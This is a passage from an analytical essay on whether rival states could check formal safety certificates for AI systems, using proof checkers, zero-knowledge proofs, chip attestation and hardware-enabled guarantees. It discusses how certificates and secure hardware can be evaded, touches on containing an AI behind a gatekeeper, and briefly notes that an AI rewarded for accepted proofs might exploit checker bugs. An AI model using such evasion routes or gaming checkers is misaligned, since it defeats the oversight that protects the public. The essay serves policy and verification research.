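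Certification doesn't require such a verifier. A regulator can reject every program without a valid proof, even though some of those programs are safe. Developers can then write programs that can be proved safe. In the example, the programmer could run P for at most a million steps, without access to the account, and treat its result as a suggested amount. The rest of the program pays out only if the amount is between zero and the balance. The program can therefore never overdraw the account, and proving this requires no knowledge of P, which could even be an AI system. A gatekeeper works on the same principle.

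Haider defines complete control as full predictability of an AI system's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. This may well be impossible, but a guarantee of one stated property does not depend on it. In the example, the account is never overdrawn, even if nobody can predict which amount P will suggest.

Rice's theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a verifier could in principle examine them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many to check in practice. The theorem matters most for AI agents that write and run their own programs. A gatekeeper would have to refuse any program that came without a proof, including safe programs that the agent could have used.

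### The DNA synthesiser

A machine that makes DNA to order raises all these difficulties. Dickson observes that the machines on sale today have no formal guarantee against being used to make smallpox. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one example, a proof that the risk of harmful applications stays below a cautious limit for any given sequence. Dickson concludes that this proof would require a precise model of everything DNA can do to people. A commenter on his essay objected that the proposals concerned narrower questions, such as whether a machine can produce certain pathogens. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had something much simpler in mind, such as a machine that refuses any sequence not on a biosafety board's list of permitted ones.

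The simplest property to prove is that the machine rejects any order containing a sequence on a list of known dangers. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so the specification can be that the machine never produces a string containing a listed sequence. The software compares each order with the list before production starts. As with the cash machine, the proof has to cover every possible order, but it requires no knowledge of biology.

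But the proof doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, even if it differs from a listed one by a single letter. The specification could extend the ban to similar sequences, because a computer can count mismatched letters. However, shared letters are only a rough guide to what a piece of DNA does, so a broad ban would block harmless research and a narrow one would let some dangerous variants through.

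Omohundro's list of permitted sequences avoids this problem by excluding anything unfamiliar. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 letters, and the machine would reject nearly all of them. A new pathogen would get through only if the board approved it by mistake. The proof would not prevent such a mistake, since it shows only that the machine follows the board's list. Biologists would have to wait for approval of each new sequence. The guarantee would also cover only machines that were built this way and had not been tampered with.

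Neither list proves that no output is dangerous, because such a proof would require a model of biology. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complex.

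Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need such a precise prediction. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so it would be enough to model contact between each protein the virus can make and each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair allows the virus to enter, it cannot infect people. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 90,000 pairs to check, far less work than simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells.

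Dickson is therefore wrong to treat complete simulation as the only option, but Ammann's condition doesn't cover every danger. HIV attaches to two different proteins on the cells it infects, so a test that looked for a single pair sufficient for entry could miss it. Rejecting anything that binds to a surface protein would be safer, but Ammann acknowledges that this would also exclude many useful drugs. Some toxins do their damage without entering a cell, and a crop disease could cause a famine without infecting people. Dickson also mentions that someone could use a gene-editing tool to insert harmful DNA directly into human cells.

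Each of the 90,000 results would also need a proven limit on its error. Hatfield-Dodds says the calculations would involve quantum chemistry and that biologists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He compares the proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann agrees that her full plan is too hard for current capabilities. It would include a stock of antibodies against every potentially dangerous protein and a ban on making any fragment for which no antibody could work.

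### Which catastrophic risks can be specified today

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" and was offered co-authorship. In his comment on Ammann's reply, he complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of frontier AI to argue that it is important. He called the approach vaporware, a term for products announced but never delivered, and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought it unfair to call the approach vaporware less than a year after the paper appeared. ARIA has since dropped the industrial phase that might have provided a demonstration.

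Ammann's answer is that many narrow applications could together protect a large part of society, even though each covers only one context. She thinks the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate. By that standard, some catastrophic risks have a plausible specification today and others do not:

| Risk | What a developer could specify now | What the specification leaves out |
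|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Nobody can change the system's data without valid credentials | Stolen credentials and physical attacks |
| Accidents when AI controls trains or power grids | The system stays in states from which a backup can recover | Conditions outside the limits assumed in the model |
| Production of known pathogens | The machine refuses listed sequences, or makes only permitted ones | Unlisted dangers, or mistakes by the board |
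| AI training beyond an agreed size | A computing cluster has performed no more than a set number of calculations | Dangerous systems that need less computing |
| Escape of a contained AI system | Its outputs leave only through a gatekeeper | What people do with the outputs it lets through |
| Creation of new pathogens | No adequate specification | Most of the biology |
| Manipulation through ordinary conversation | No adequate specification | How people respond to what they read |

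In the first five rows, the specification describes something that engineers build and control, such as an access rule or a limit on a machine. They can also redesign these systems to make the proof easier, as the bank did when it capped withdrawals. The last two rows concern the effects of new molecules on living things and of words on people, and nobody can redesign living things or people to make a proof easier. A treaty could require proofs about the infrastructure and laboratories that a dangerous AI system might attack or misuse, and about the barriers around the system itself, but it could not yet require a proof that a general-purpose model will never help to cause a catastrophe.

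## Could a rival state check and accept a safety certificate?

A government with a valid safety proof for its power grid or its DNA synthesisers still has to convince its rivals. Dalrymple and colleagues claim that certificates can do this with minimal trust, but a certificate shows only that a system is safe if certain premises hold. A rival can check for itself that the conclusion follows from the premises, at least if it receives the system along with the proof. It then has to decide whether it believes the premises, and agreement on those is much harder to reach. Even friendly states have found it difficult to recognise one another's security certificates.

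### What the other state has to see

The grid controller's developer would have to give inspectors the specification, the world model and the certificate. Inspectors would normally need the controller's weights too, because the certificate covers the controller and the world model together.

Each disclosure carries a risk. An enemy can use a detailed model of a grid to choose which substations to attack. Anyone who has the weights can copy the controller or search for inputs that make it fail. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues point out in *Certified but Private* (2026) that weights can also leak information about the training data. In ARIA's original plan, Dalrymple wanted the tools for writing models and checking certificates to be open to everyone, so that states could use them to verify each other's AI systems against international norms. But he wanted the organisation that trained the systems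 to keep its weights, and even most of its algorithms, secret.

### Independent proof checkers

A state should not use a checker that its rival supplies, because the rival could have planted a flaw. It can write its own, since a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. Programmers have written more than a dozen independent checkers for the proof language Metamath. The state should also use its own compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code.

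An honest mistake in the checker could do as much damage as a planted one. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that users of Coq, a widely used proof system with a much larger core than Metamath's, had found about one critical bug a year. Most such bugs are unlikely to affect an ordinary proof by accident, but a dishonest state could look for one, and an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might find one without being asked.

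Running several checkers makes this much harder, but the benefit depends on their faults being independent, and in practice the faults would probably overlap. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to the same specification, then ran a million tests. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. It would therefore help if the checkers had different methods as well as different authors.

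When two checkers disagree, the states can find the exact line of the proof that one accepts and the other rejects, and look up the rule that applies. Disputes over behavioural tests rarely end so clearly, because each side can argue that the other chose the wrong tests.

Even a perfect checker would accept some dishonest certificates. Suppose one assumption in a 50,000-line model of a power grid is that a certain cable never carries more than 500 megawatts, but two others together imply that it is carrying 600. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the developer could prove that the risk of a blackout is zero. Inspectors can guard against this by asking for one complete hour-by-hour example of a grid that meets every assumption. If the checker confirms the example, the assumptions cannot contradict each other.

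A developer could also give a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning, for example by counting power stations under construction as part of the reserve. The proof would then be correct, but it would prove something other than what the inspectors thought. They would have to trace every term in the specification back to its definition, and an automatic checker can't do that for them.

### How a proof can hide what it proves

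A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A puzzle about colouring a map shows how this can work.

Imagine a map with 100 borders between countries. State A claims it can colour the map with only three colours so that no two neighbours match, and it wants to convince state B without revealing the colouring. State A randomly swaps the three colours around, for instance turning all the red countries blue, the blue ones green and the green ones red. It then seals the colour of each country in a separate envelope. State B picks any border and opens the envelopes for the two countries on either side. If the colours differ, state A collects the envelopes and the two states repeat the process with a new random swap.

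If A has no valid colouring, at least one of the 100 borders must have the same colour on both sides or an envelope that doesn't contain a colour. B therefore has at least a 1% chance of catching A in each round. After 2,000 rounds, the chance that A has escaped detection is about two in a billion. Yet B has learned nothing about the colouring, because in every round it saw only two different colours chosen at random.

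In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that the method extends from maps to any statement that has a reasonably short proof. A computer can translate the statement into a colouring puzzle of this kind, which anyone who knows the proof can solve. In principle, state A could therefore show that its secret controller meets a public specification relative to a public world model.

Digital systems replace the envelope with a *commitment*, a string of data that fixes a value without revealing it, and they need far fewer rounds. If a proof of 1.3 million lines contained one false line, an inspector who read 10,000 lines at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Modern systems avoid this problem by turning the calculation into polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree one million can have the same value at no more than a million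 points. If there are 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a test at one random point will almost certainly expose an error, wherever it occurred in the calculation.

The inspector doesn't have to take part, either. A scrambling function can compute the random choices from the commitments, so the prover cannot pick those choices to its advantage. The result is a single file that every treaty party can check separately.

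Zero-knowledge proofs add to what a rival state must trust. An ordinary formal proof remains valid however powerful the prover's computers are, but most practical zero-knowledge proofs are sound only if the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems. Zhong and colleagues' system, for example, uses cryptographic commitments that a large quantum computer could break. Some other systems need a secret number during set-up, and anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, so rivals would have good reason to insist on a system without one.

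There is also a limit to what such a proof can usefully hide. If state A concealed its world model, it could prove that the controller is safe in a world where nothing ever goes wrong. State B must be able to read the model's assumptions, or at least know enough about them to judge whether they are cautious. Cryptography can help with the second option through a *range proof*, which shows that a hidden number lies between two public limits. A could prove that its secret model assumes a failure rate of at least 2% for every power station, without revealing any station's exact rate. B would still have to decide whether 2% was cautious enough.

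### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

In 2024 Dalrymple wrote that zero-knowledge proofs require a substantial but declining amount of computation. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Recent measurements support both descriptions.

PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues built at Yale University and the University of Illinois, is the closest work to a hidden safety certificate. It proves the same narrow kind of property as the VGG-16 benchmark, about slight changes to one particular input, but keeps the network's weights secret. PANDA handled a network with 2.9 million weights, while the previous system of this type could handle only about 100 because its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

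PANDA first uses a standard verification tool, which encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and follows these limits through the network. Finding good lines takes a long search, but PANDA leaves the search out of the cryptographic proof, which shows only that the chosen lines are valid. For some types of neuron, the natural argument for validity splits into cases, and revealing which case applies would reveal something about the weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore devised a four-point test that is the same in every case.

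For one of the largest networks, which recognises handwritten digits, PANDA took 226 seconds on a single processor core to produce a proof and just under 10 seconds to check it. The standard tool, which provides no secrecy, needed 0.44 seconds, so producing the proof took about 500 times as long. The timed versions of the protocols don't yet hide anything, but Zhong and colleagues estimate that full secrecy would add only a small constant factor.

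Inspectors would still see the network's general layout, though the developer could disguise its exact size with dummy neurons. The proof is for a version of the network whose numbers have been rounded. In the tests, rounding never changed whether the tool could certify a picture, but there is no proof that it never will. A competing system called Azkaban accounts for rounding errors, but its proofs are slower and larger.

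Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, about 345,000 times as many as PANDA has handled. If the running time grew as the theory predicts, a simple network of that size and the same depth would take about 1,450 years on one core, or roughly seven weeks on 10,000 cores. A government could afford that, but the result would be a hidden proof about slight changes to one input, which wouldn't establish that a general-purpose model is safe. Nobody knows how to write a certificate that would, and cryptography can only hide a certificate once someone has written it.

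Researchers have worked with larger models on an easier problem, proving that a secret model produced a given answer. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists two well-known examples, zkLLM and zkGPT. The developers of zkLLM reported in 2024 that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes, for a pass that a graphics processor can compute in less than a second. In 2025 zkGPT needed under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework designed to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, while keeping proof size and checking time constant. Part of the saving comes from reusing work on weights that stay the same between answers.

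Such proofs may help inspectors match a certificate to the system that is running, but they don't show whether the answer was safe.

A sealed room may protect secrets with less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposes examining sensitive records on computers with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they improve enough to be the better choice. For a safety certificate, both states could bring their own checkers into such a room, and only the result, "valid" or "invalid", would leave it. This would take about as much computation as an ordinary check, but both states would have to trust the room and its equipment.

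### The warhead test

Arms control has faced a similar problem. Before a state dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real, but the state cannot let them learn its design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof.

The host state provides a reference warhead, which both sides accept as genuine, and the object it wants counted. The inspectors send neutrons through each and measure how many reach an array of detectors on the far side. Normally the pattern would reveal the design, as an X-ray would. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with a fixed total minus the count a genuine warhead would produce there.

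Suppose the total is 1,000. A thick part of the warhead lets 400 neutrons through, so the host loads the detector behind it with 600. A thin part lets 900 through, so the host loads that detector with 100. If the object is genuine, both detectors end up at about 1,000, give or take 32, and the inspectors see a uniform result with no image in it. The random variation is also the same everywhere, so it doesn't reveal the design. If a fake lets 550 neutrons through the thick part, that detector reads about 1,150, far outside the normal variation.

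The host might try to load one set of detectors to suit a fake. But the inspectors decide at random which set goes with the reference and which with the object, so the host would be caught in about half of trials. Its chance of passing ten trials undetected would be roughly one in 1,000.

Glaser and his co-authors tested the idea in computer simulations, using a model of a metal and plastic object that contained no nuclear material. The method detected when part of the metal was missing. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of small metal cubes. This work showed that rivals could, in principle, verify a fact about a secret object without learning the secret, but not that the method works on real warheads under treaty conditions.

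The method also relies on the reference warhead being genuine. If the host could replace both the reference and the warhead being tested with identical fakes, they would pass. Inspectors might prevent this by choosing the reference themselves from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to defend itself with dummies. Nobody has a comparable reference for AI, a system that both sides accept as safe and could compare others with. The two sides also agree on what a warhead treaty should count, but they may disagree about the model of the world that a safety certificate depends on.

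### When two states believe different models

Suppose state A's engineers put the chance that the grid's reserve falls in any hour at 0.1, while state B's put it at 0.3. A certifies that the risk of a blackout is at most about two in a million if the grid starts with six blocks of spare capacity. B's checker confirms that the proof is valid, but under B's own model the same grid has a 0.6% risk of a blackout, so B rejects the certificate.

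Definition 3.1 allows a guarantee to cover a set of world models, and here one certificate can satisfy both states. The cautious certificate described earlier, which allows for any chance of a fall up to 0.3, gives them both a limit of two in a million, but only if the grid starts with 16 blocks instead of six. By A's estimate, the risk was already acceptable with six blocks and the ten extra blocks reduce it to less than one in a quadrillion, so A would be adding them only because of B's doubts.

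If the states used a compromise value of 0.2, between their two estimates, they would have a valid proof based on a number that neither of them believes. The grid would then need only ten blocks, but if B is right, the true risk with ten blocks is about one in 4,800, roughly 100 times the agreed limit.

They could instead treat each model as having some chance of being right and average the risks. This is more defensible, but it saves surprisingly few blocks. With equal weights, the grid needs 15 blocks. It still needs 11 if B's model gets a weight of only 1%, because when the limit is two in a million, even a small chance of a large risk accounts for nearly all of the average.

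The two states could better settle the matter with evidence, by running the grid with a large reserve for 100 hours and counting how often the reserve falls. A's model predicts about ten falls and B's about 30. If they agree beforehand to adopt A's figure after 18 falls or fewer, and B's otherwise, they have less than a 1% chance of choosing the wrong one, provided that one of the figures is right and the hours are independent. The grid could start with 16 blocks under a short certificate, and A could apply for a lower requirement after the trial. B might still object that the trial took place in mild weather, or that A had prepared the grid specially for it.

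A state may also have reasons to exaggerate. If B competes with A, it gains from making A's systems expensive to certify, and a pessimistic model does exactly that:

| Chance of a fall that B insists on | Blocks needed for a risk of two in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 33 |
| 0.45 | 66 |
| 0.5 or more | No reserve is large enough |

Requiring every party to accept the premises would therefore give each of them a veto, while letting the developer's state choose the premises would make the certificate worthless to everybody else. A treaty would need an agreed procedure between these extremes, such as a panel of engineers from several countries that sets the figures and revises them as evidence comes in.

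### Bargaining over the specification

States may also disagree about how much risk to accept, even if they share a model. ARIA anticipated this problem within societies, though it paid less attention to rival governments. In October 2024, in a call on sociotechnical integration, it offered £3.4 million for research on how groups with different goals and attitudes to risk could agree on specifications. It asked for methods of public deliberation and for *quantitative bargaining solutions*, which are formulas for finding a fair compromise when deliberation doesn't produce agreement.

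The call suggests using a *societal risk curve*, which shows how often people will accept accidents of each size. Engineers already use these curves for nuclear power and aviation. For example, a curve might allow an accident that kills ten people once every 1,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 people only once every million years. Two states could each draw their own curve and require a system to stay below both.

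ARIA chose six teams. At the University of Warwick, Markus Brill is studying how to combine many people's preferences about safety into one specification. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on deliberation. A team from the University of Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA is developing ways to verify safety while preserving privacy, the technical problem PANDA addresses. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann still lists as open how to bargain when the parties' attitudes to risk are only partly known, and how to adapt zero-knowledge proofs to problems of the necessary size.

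In the grid example, settling a dispute over acceptable risk takes far fewer extra blocks than settling a dispute over facts. If both states accept A's figure of 0.1, tightening the limit from one in 100,000 to one in a million takes only one extra block, and a limit of one in a billion takes ten blocks in all. Accepting B's figure of 0.3 adds ten blocks by itself. The same pattern holds wherever extra safety margin reduces the risk exponentially, as it does here. In those cases, negotiators could reasonably give way on the specification and should spend most of their effort on the world model. Bargaining formulas are less suited to that task because they are designed to find a fair division between what people want, and the true chance of a fall doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

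### Secret knowledge and military systems

The two states could not discuss some disagreements over premises openly. State B might believe the higher figure because its intelligence service has found a weakness in A's grid or planted malware in it. B could not explain its objection without revealing the secret, so A would see only a rival demanding ten more blocks without giving a reason.

The world model may also contain knowledge that nobody should publish. For example, a full list of the DNA sequences that a synthesiser must refuse would be useful to anyone trying to make a weapon. In this case, developers could prove that the synthesiser refuses every sequence on its list, whatever the list contains, and other states could check the proof without seeing the list. Those states would then need separate assurance that the list was complete, perhaps from a small group of biologists whom all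 the parties trusted.

This doesn't work as well for military AI, where much of the specification is secret too. A rule stating when an autonomous drone may fire would tell an enemy how to avoid being fired at. The world model would have to describe an enemy who is trying to defeat the system, and the most useful information about that enemy is usually classified. The system is also meant to cause some harm, so states would first have to agree on which harms count as failures.

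Even within one country, people dispute who should decide how much risk is tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the rush to adopt military AI has left this decision to technologists, often out of public view, when legislatures and governments should make it. It contrasts this with established military practice, such as the US standard MIL-STD-882, which aims to eliminate hazards where possible. If a government's own legislature hasn't approved a limit on risk, a foreign government has little reason to treat that limit as a settled commitment.

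Civilian and military systems may also use the same model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the defence contractors Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin work with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta respectively. It recalls a similar difficulty under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, because the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 one. No such measurement reveals whether a copy of an AI model will balance a power grid or select targets. A certificate for a grid controller applies only to that controller in that setting, so it would not limit a military system built from the same weights.

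States would probably exempt their armed forces, or let inspectors see only the parts of a system that keep it within certain limits. A geofence like the one on Boeing's helicopter could plausibly be opened to inspection in this way. Its specification can be as simple as a boundary on a map, although a state at war would want to be able to move it.

### The Common Criteria precedent

States already recognise one another's certificates for secure computer products, such as firewalls and smart cards. The Common Criteria, the standard mentioned earlier with seL4, has seven levels of assurance. Level 1 requires little more than testing against a description of the product, while level 7 requires a formally verified design. Licensed laboratories carry out the evaluations and a national body issues the certificates. About 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which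 lets a company certify a product once for all of them. The members include the United States and many of its allies, but not China or Russia.

Under the arrangement's current text, from 2014, members generally recognise one another's certificates only up to level 2. They recognise certificates up to level 4 if the evaluation follows a *collaborative protection profile*, a set of requirements for one type of product written jointly by experts from several countries. For a product with a level 7 certificate, other members need to recognise only the part of the evaluation that level 2 would have required. Recognition has narrowed since the previous text, from 2000, which covered all products up to level 4.

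The conditions in the text help explain why it stops there. Members must be satisfied that a foreign evaluation used accepted criteria and methods, but the highest levels had no complete set of accepted methods. The common evaluators' manual in force in 2014 gave no general guidance on several of the formal requirements, so evaluators had to consult their national authority. Two laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product, and a foreign government could not easily tell which was right. The members lowered the general limit because they wanted results that other laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost.

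A machine-checked proof would remove much of this difficulty, since a foreign government could recheck it instead of relying on a laboratory's judgement. The level 7 rules were not designed for such rechecking; they require formal arguments about the design, which human evaluators assess along with a large amount of other documentation. The precedent is therefore less discouraging for formal proof than it first appears, because states declined to rely on foreign experts' opinions of formal work but have not been offered, on a comparable scale, proofs they could check themselves.

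The precedent is more discouraging on premises. A product's maker normally writes the document stating the assumptions for its evaluation. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000, based on a profile that assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. The certificate was genuine, but it offered little assurance to anyone who connected the system to the internet. The members address this problem by writing profiles jointly, much as the panel of engineers could set the figures for a power grid. Writing a joint profile can take years, even among countries on good terms.

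The text also lets a member refuse to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information or recognition would conflict with the member's laws. Governments kept the final decision on the systems that mattered most to them, even though they were mostly dealing with friendly states.

A smaller group of European countries went further under the SOG-IS agreement, recognising certificates up to level 7 for a few types of product, including smart cards. Their laboratories had worked together for years on a shared list of attacks that a card must withstand, and the national authorities examined one another's work. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an agreement covering one kind of system, such as DNA synthesisers. The states' engineers would have written the specification together, and each state could run the proof itself.

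## How would inspectors know that the certified system is the one running?

Suppose several states have agreed on a specification for grid controllers, and each state's own checker has accepted the certificate for state A's controller. The certificate applies only to that exact controller. A could install a different one the next day, and the proof would still be valid but would not apply to the system running the power stations.

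Inspectors can connect the certificate to the running system through a chain of evidence that begins with a fingerprint of the certified files and ends at the chip. The cryptography in this chain is strong, but the hardware is much weaker because state A owns it and researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of commercial chips.

### Fingerprints and signed reports

A *cryptographic hash* is a short number computed from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ values. Changing a single weight in the controller gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files that share a hash. When a checker accepts a certificate, it can also output the hash of the files it examined. Inspectors then have a number that identifies the certified controller, even if they never saw its weights.

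Inspectors still need to know which files the machine in the control room has loaded. *Attestation* is a chip's signed report on its own software. The chip holds a secret key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read. At start-up, a small program built into the chip checks the next program before handing over to it, and so on up to the controller. The chip then signs the hash of what it has loaded. Inspectors send a fresh random number for the chip to include in its reply, so A cannot replay an old answer. They check the signature against the manufacturer's list of public keys and compare the hash with the one on the certificate.

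The same hardware could run the safety check itself. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. An auditor can then test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer doesn't see the test questions. The project's prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute has used similar technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

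Under a treaty, the enclave could run a proof checker instead of a benchmark, so the result would not depend on whether the model could detect that it was being tested. But every party would have to trust the hardware's supplier, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. American inspectors might have to rely on a key that Huawei had put in a chip, and Chinese inspectors on a key from Nvidia.

Attestation also doesn't show what the machine is connected to. State A could keep the certified controller running while another computer operated the power stations. To prevent this, each station could accept only commands signed with a key that the attested machine holds. Inspectors would then have to examine the stations as well.

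### Which changes void a certificate

A hash changes with every edit, even a harmless one. If a developer fine-tunes the controller by training the finished network a little further, the new weights no longer match the certificate. This strictness is appropriate because even brief training could insert a backdoor. A system that keeps learning while it runs would need a new certificate after every adjustment, unless the proof also covered the learning rule.

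Some important changes leave the weights untouched. A language model may become more dangerous when its operator connects it to a payment system or lets it run programs. The certified package and its hash therefore have to include the list of tools, permissions and standing instructions. Other changes happen outside the computer. If a city builds a large data centre, demand on the grid may exceed what the world model allows. The hash would still match, but one of the proof's premises would be false. Only a runtime monitor or an expiry date can deal with such changes.

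When engineers discover a security flaw in the controller's software, they want to fix it at once, but the fix voids the certificate. A treaty could let the operator switch to the certified backup controller until the repaired version has its own proof. The backup costs more to run, so the operator would have a good reason to find the new proof quickly.

A gatekeeper that checks every decision in real time avoids much of this work. If the proof covers only the gatekeeper and assumes nothing about the AI system behind it, the developer can retrain that system every day without a new certificate. Real-time checks protect people only while the operator keeps them on, but attestation can provide evidence that they are on.

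Inspectors may also need to retire a certificate that turns out to be faulty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chips that stop working unless they periodically receive a licence. Each licence names the oldest software version that the chip may still run. A licence is a signed message, so it can reach a chip that has no internet connection. If licences last three months, a state can delay an unwelcome update for up to three months. Shorter licences shorten this delay but give operators more work. To stop any one government from shutting down a rival's computers, the chips could require signatures from several states, with more signatures for bigger changes.

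### Attacks on secure chips

All of this depends on the chip's secret key staying secret. Anyone who extracts it can program an ordinary computer to answer the inspectors' questions with the certified hash and a genuine signature, whatever software is really running.

Secure hardware has a poor record so far. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected computing technologies. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which its owner always has.

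Baker and colleagues trace the problem partly to commercial incentives, because security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

If a chip can't resist tampering by its owner, inspectors can still try to ensure that tampering leaves traces. They could use seals, cameras and enclosures with a fine conducting mesh in the walls, whose electrical properties change if somebody drills through it. Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, and they think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available now. They consider it much harder to defeat the enclosures on a large share of a data centre's chips without anybody noticing.

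The number of chips matters because inspectors would mostly work from samples. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests thoroughly testing about one in 1,000 finished devices. If a state had slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, compared with 0.1% for a single doctored device. Sampling is a reasonable defence against secret training runs, which need thousands of chips, but a poor one for a grid controller that fits on a single server. Inspectors would do better to guard such servers continuously, which is practical when there are only a few.

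### Chips that refuse uncertified software

Attestation reports what a chip has loaded but doesn't stop a state from loading something else. The certification scheme that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed would prevent this with chips that run only programs with a valid proof. They call such chips *provably compliant hardware* and compare the restriction to a law of physics, because software couldn't get round it. Operating systems would carry proofs too, and industry standards would set stricter specifications for riskier systems.

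A proof checker is small enough to build into a chip, but guaranteeing that the chip always uses it is much harder. A proof about hardware has to treat a physical object as a computation, and Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the error in that approximation as an open problem. They would also like a proof that a device with sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and so on detects every physically possible attack. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the device could erase its keys or destroy some of its parts. They concede that an enemy might trigger these defences to disable the hardware.

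Tegmark and Omohundro cite Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which create secure enclaves, as an example of existing technology. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have found many vulnerabilities in the same product. Intel's product shows that chip makers can sell the basic functions, but not that those functions would withstand a hostile state, let alone the superintelligent adversary that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind.

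Verification is also harder for large AI systems because a frontier model runs on many chips at once. Petrie and Aarne point out that each chip on its own may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications. One chip's share of the work doesn't show whether the whole program is the certified one, so the chips would have to exchange information.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

ARIA commissioned three reports, based on an idea of Dalrymple's, that give a more detailed design. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025), proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a *guarantee processor*. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The guarantee processor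 can therefore check what the AI chip is doing, encrypt the results and sign statements about them. The guarantee processors in a data centre also exchange messages, so together they can verify facts about a program that runs on all of the chips.

The second chip's design can be public, because the chip contains no trade secrets and doesn't have to be especially fast. Petrie and Aarne would give it enough computing power to repeat about 1/192 of the work of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If it rechecked a random 1/192 of the results, an operator who falsified one result would nearly always escape detection, but one who falsified 1,000 would have only about a 0.5% chance of escaping.

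Petrie and colleagues list many rules that such a system could verify or enforce. It could confirm roughly where a chip is, or keep a model's weights encrypted so that they work only on approved chips. It could also run a required safety test during training and halt training if the model failed. None of the three reports is mainly about proofs of safety, but a guarantee processor can run general-purpose programs, so it could presumably compare hashes or run a proof checker. That would make it a practical form of provably compliant hardware, though without a proof that the enclosure is secure.

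Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. Every message between chips would carry a log of the calculations that could have contributed to it. For a cluster of a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes. A developer might try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and feeding it into a second run as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processors could therefore require an auditor to vouch for all incoming data, or hold the data for three months. With a limit of 10²⁶ calculations per run, reaching 10²⁷ in this way would take at least 30 months.

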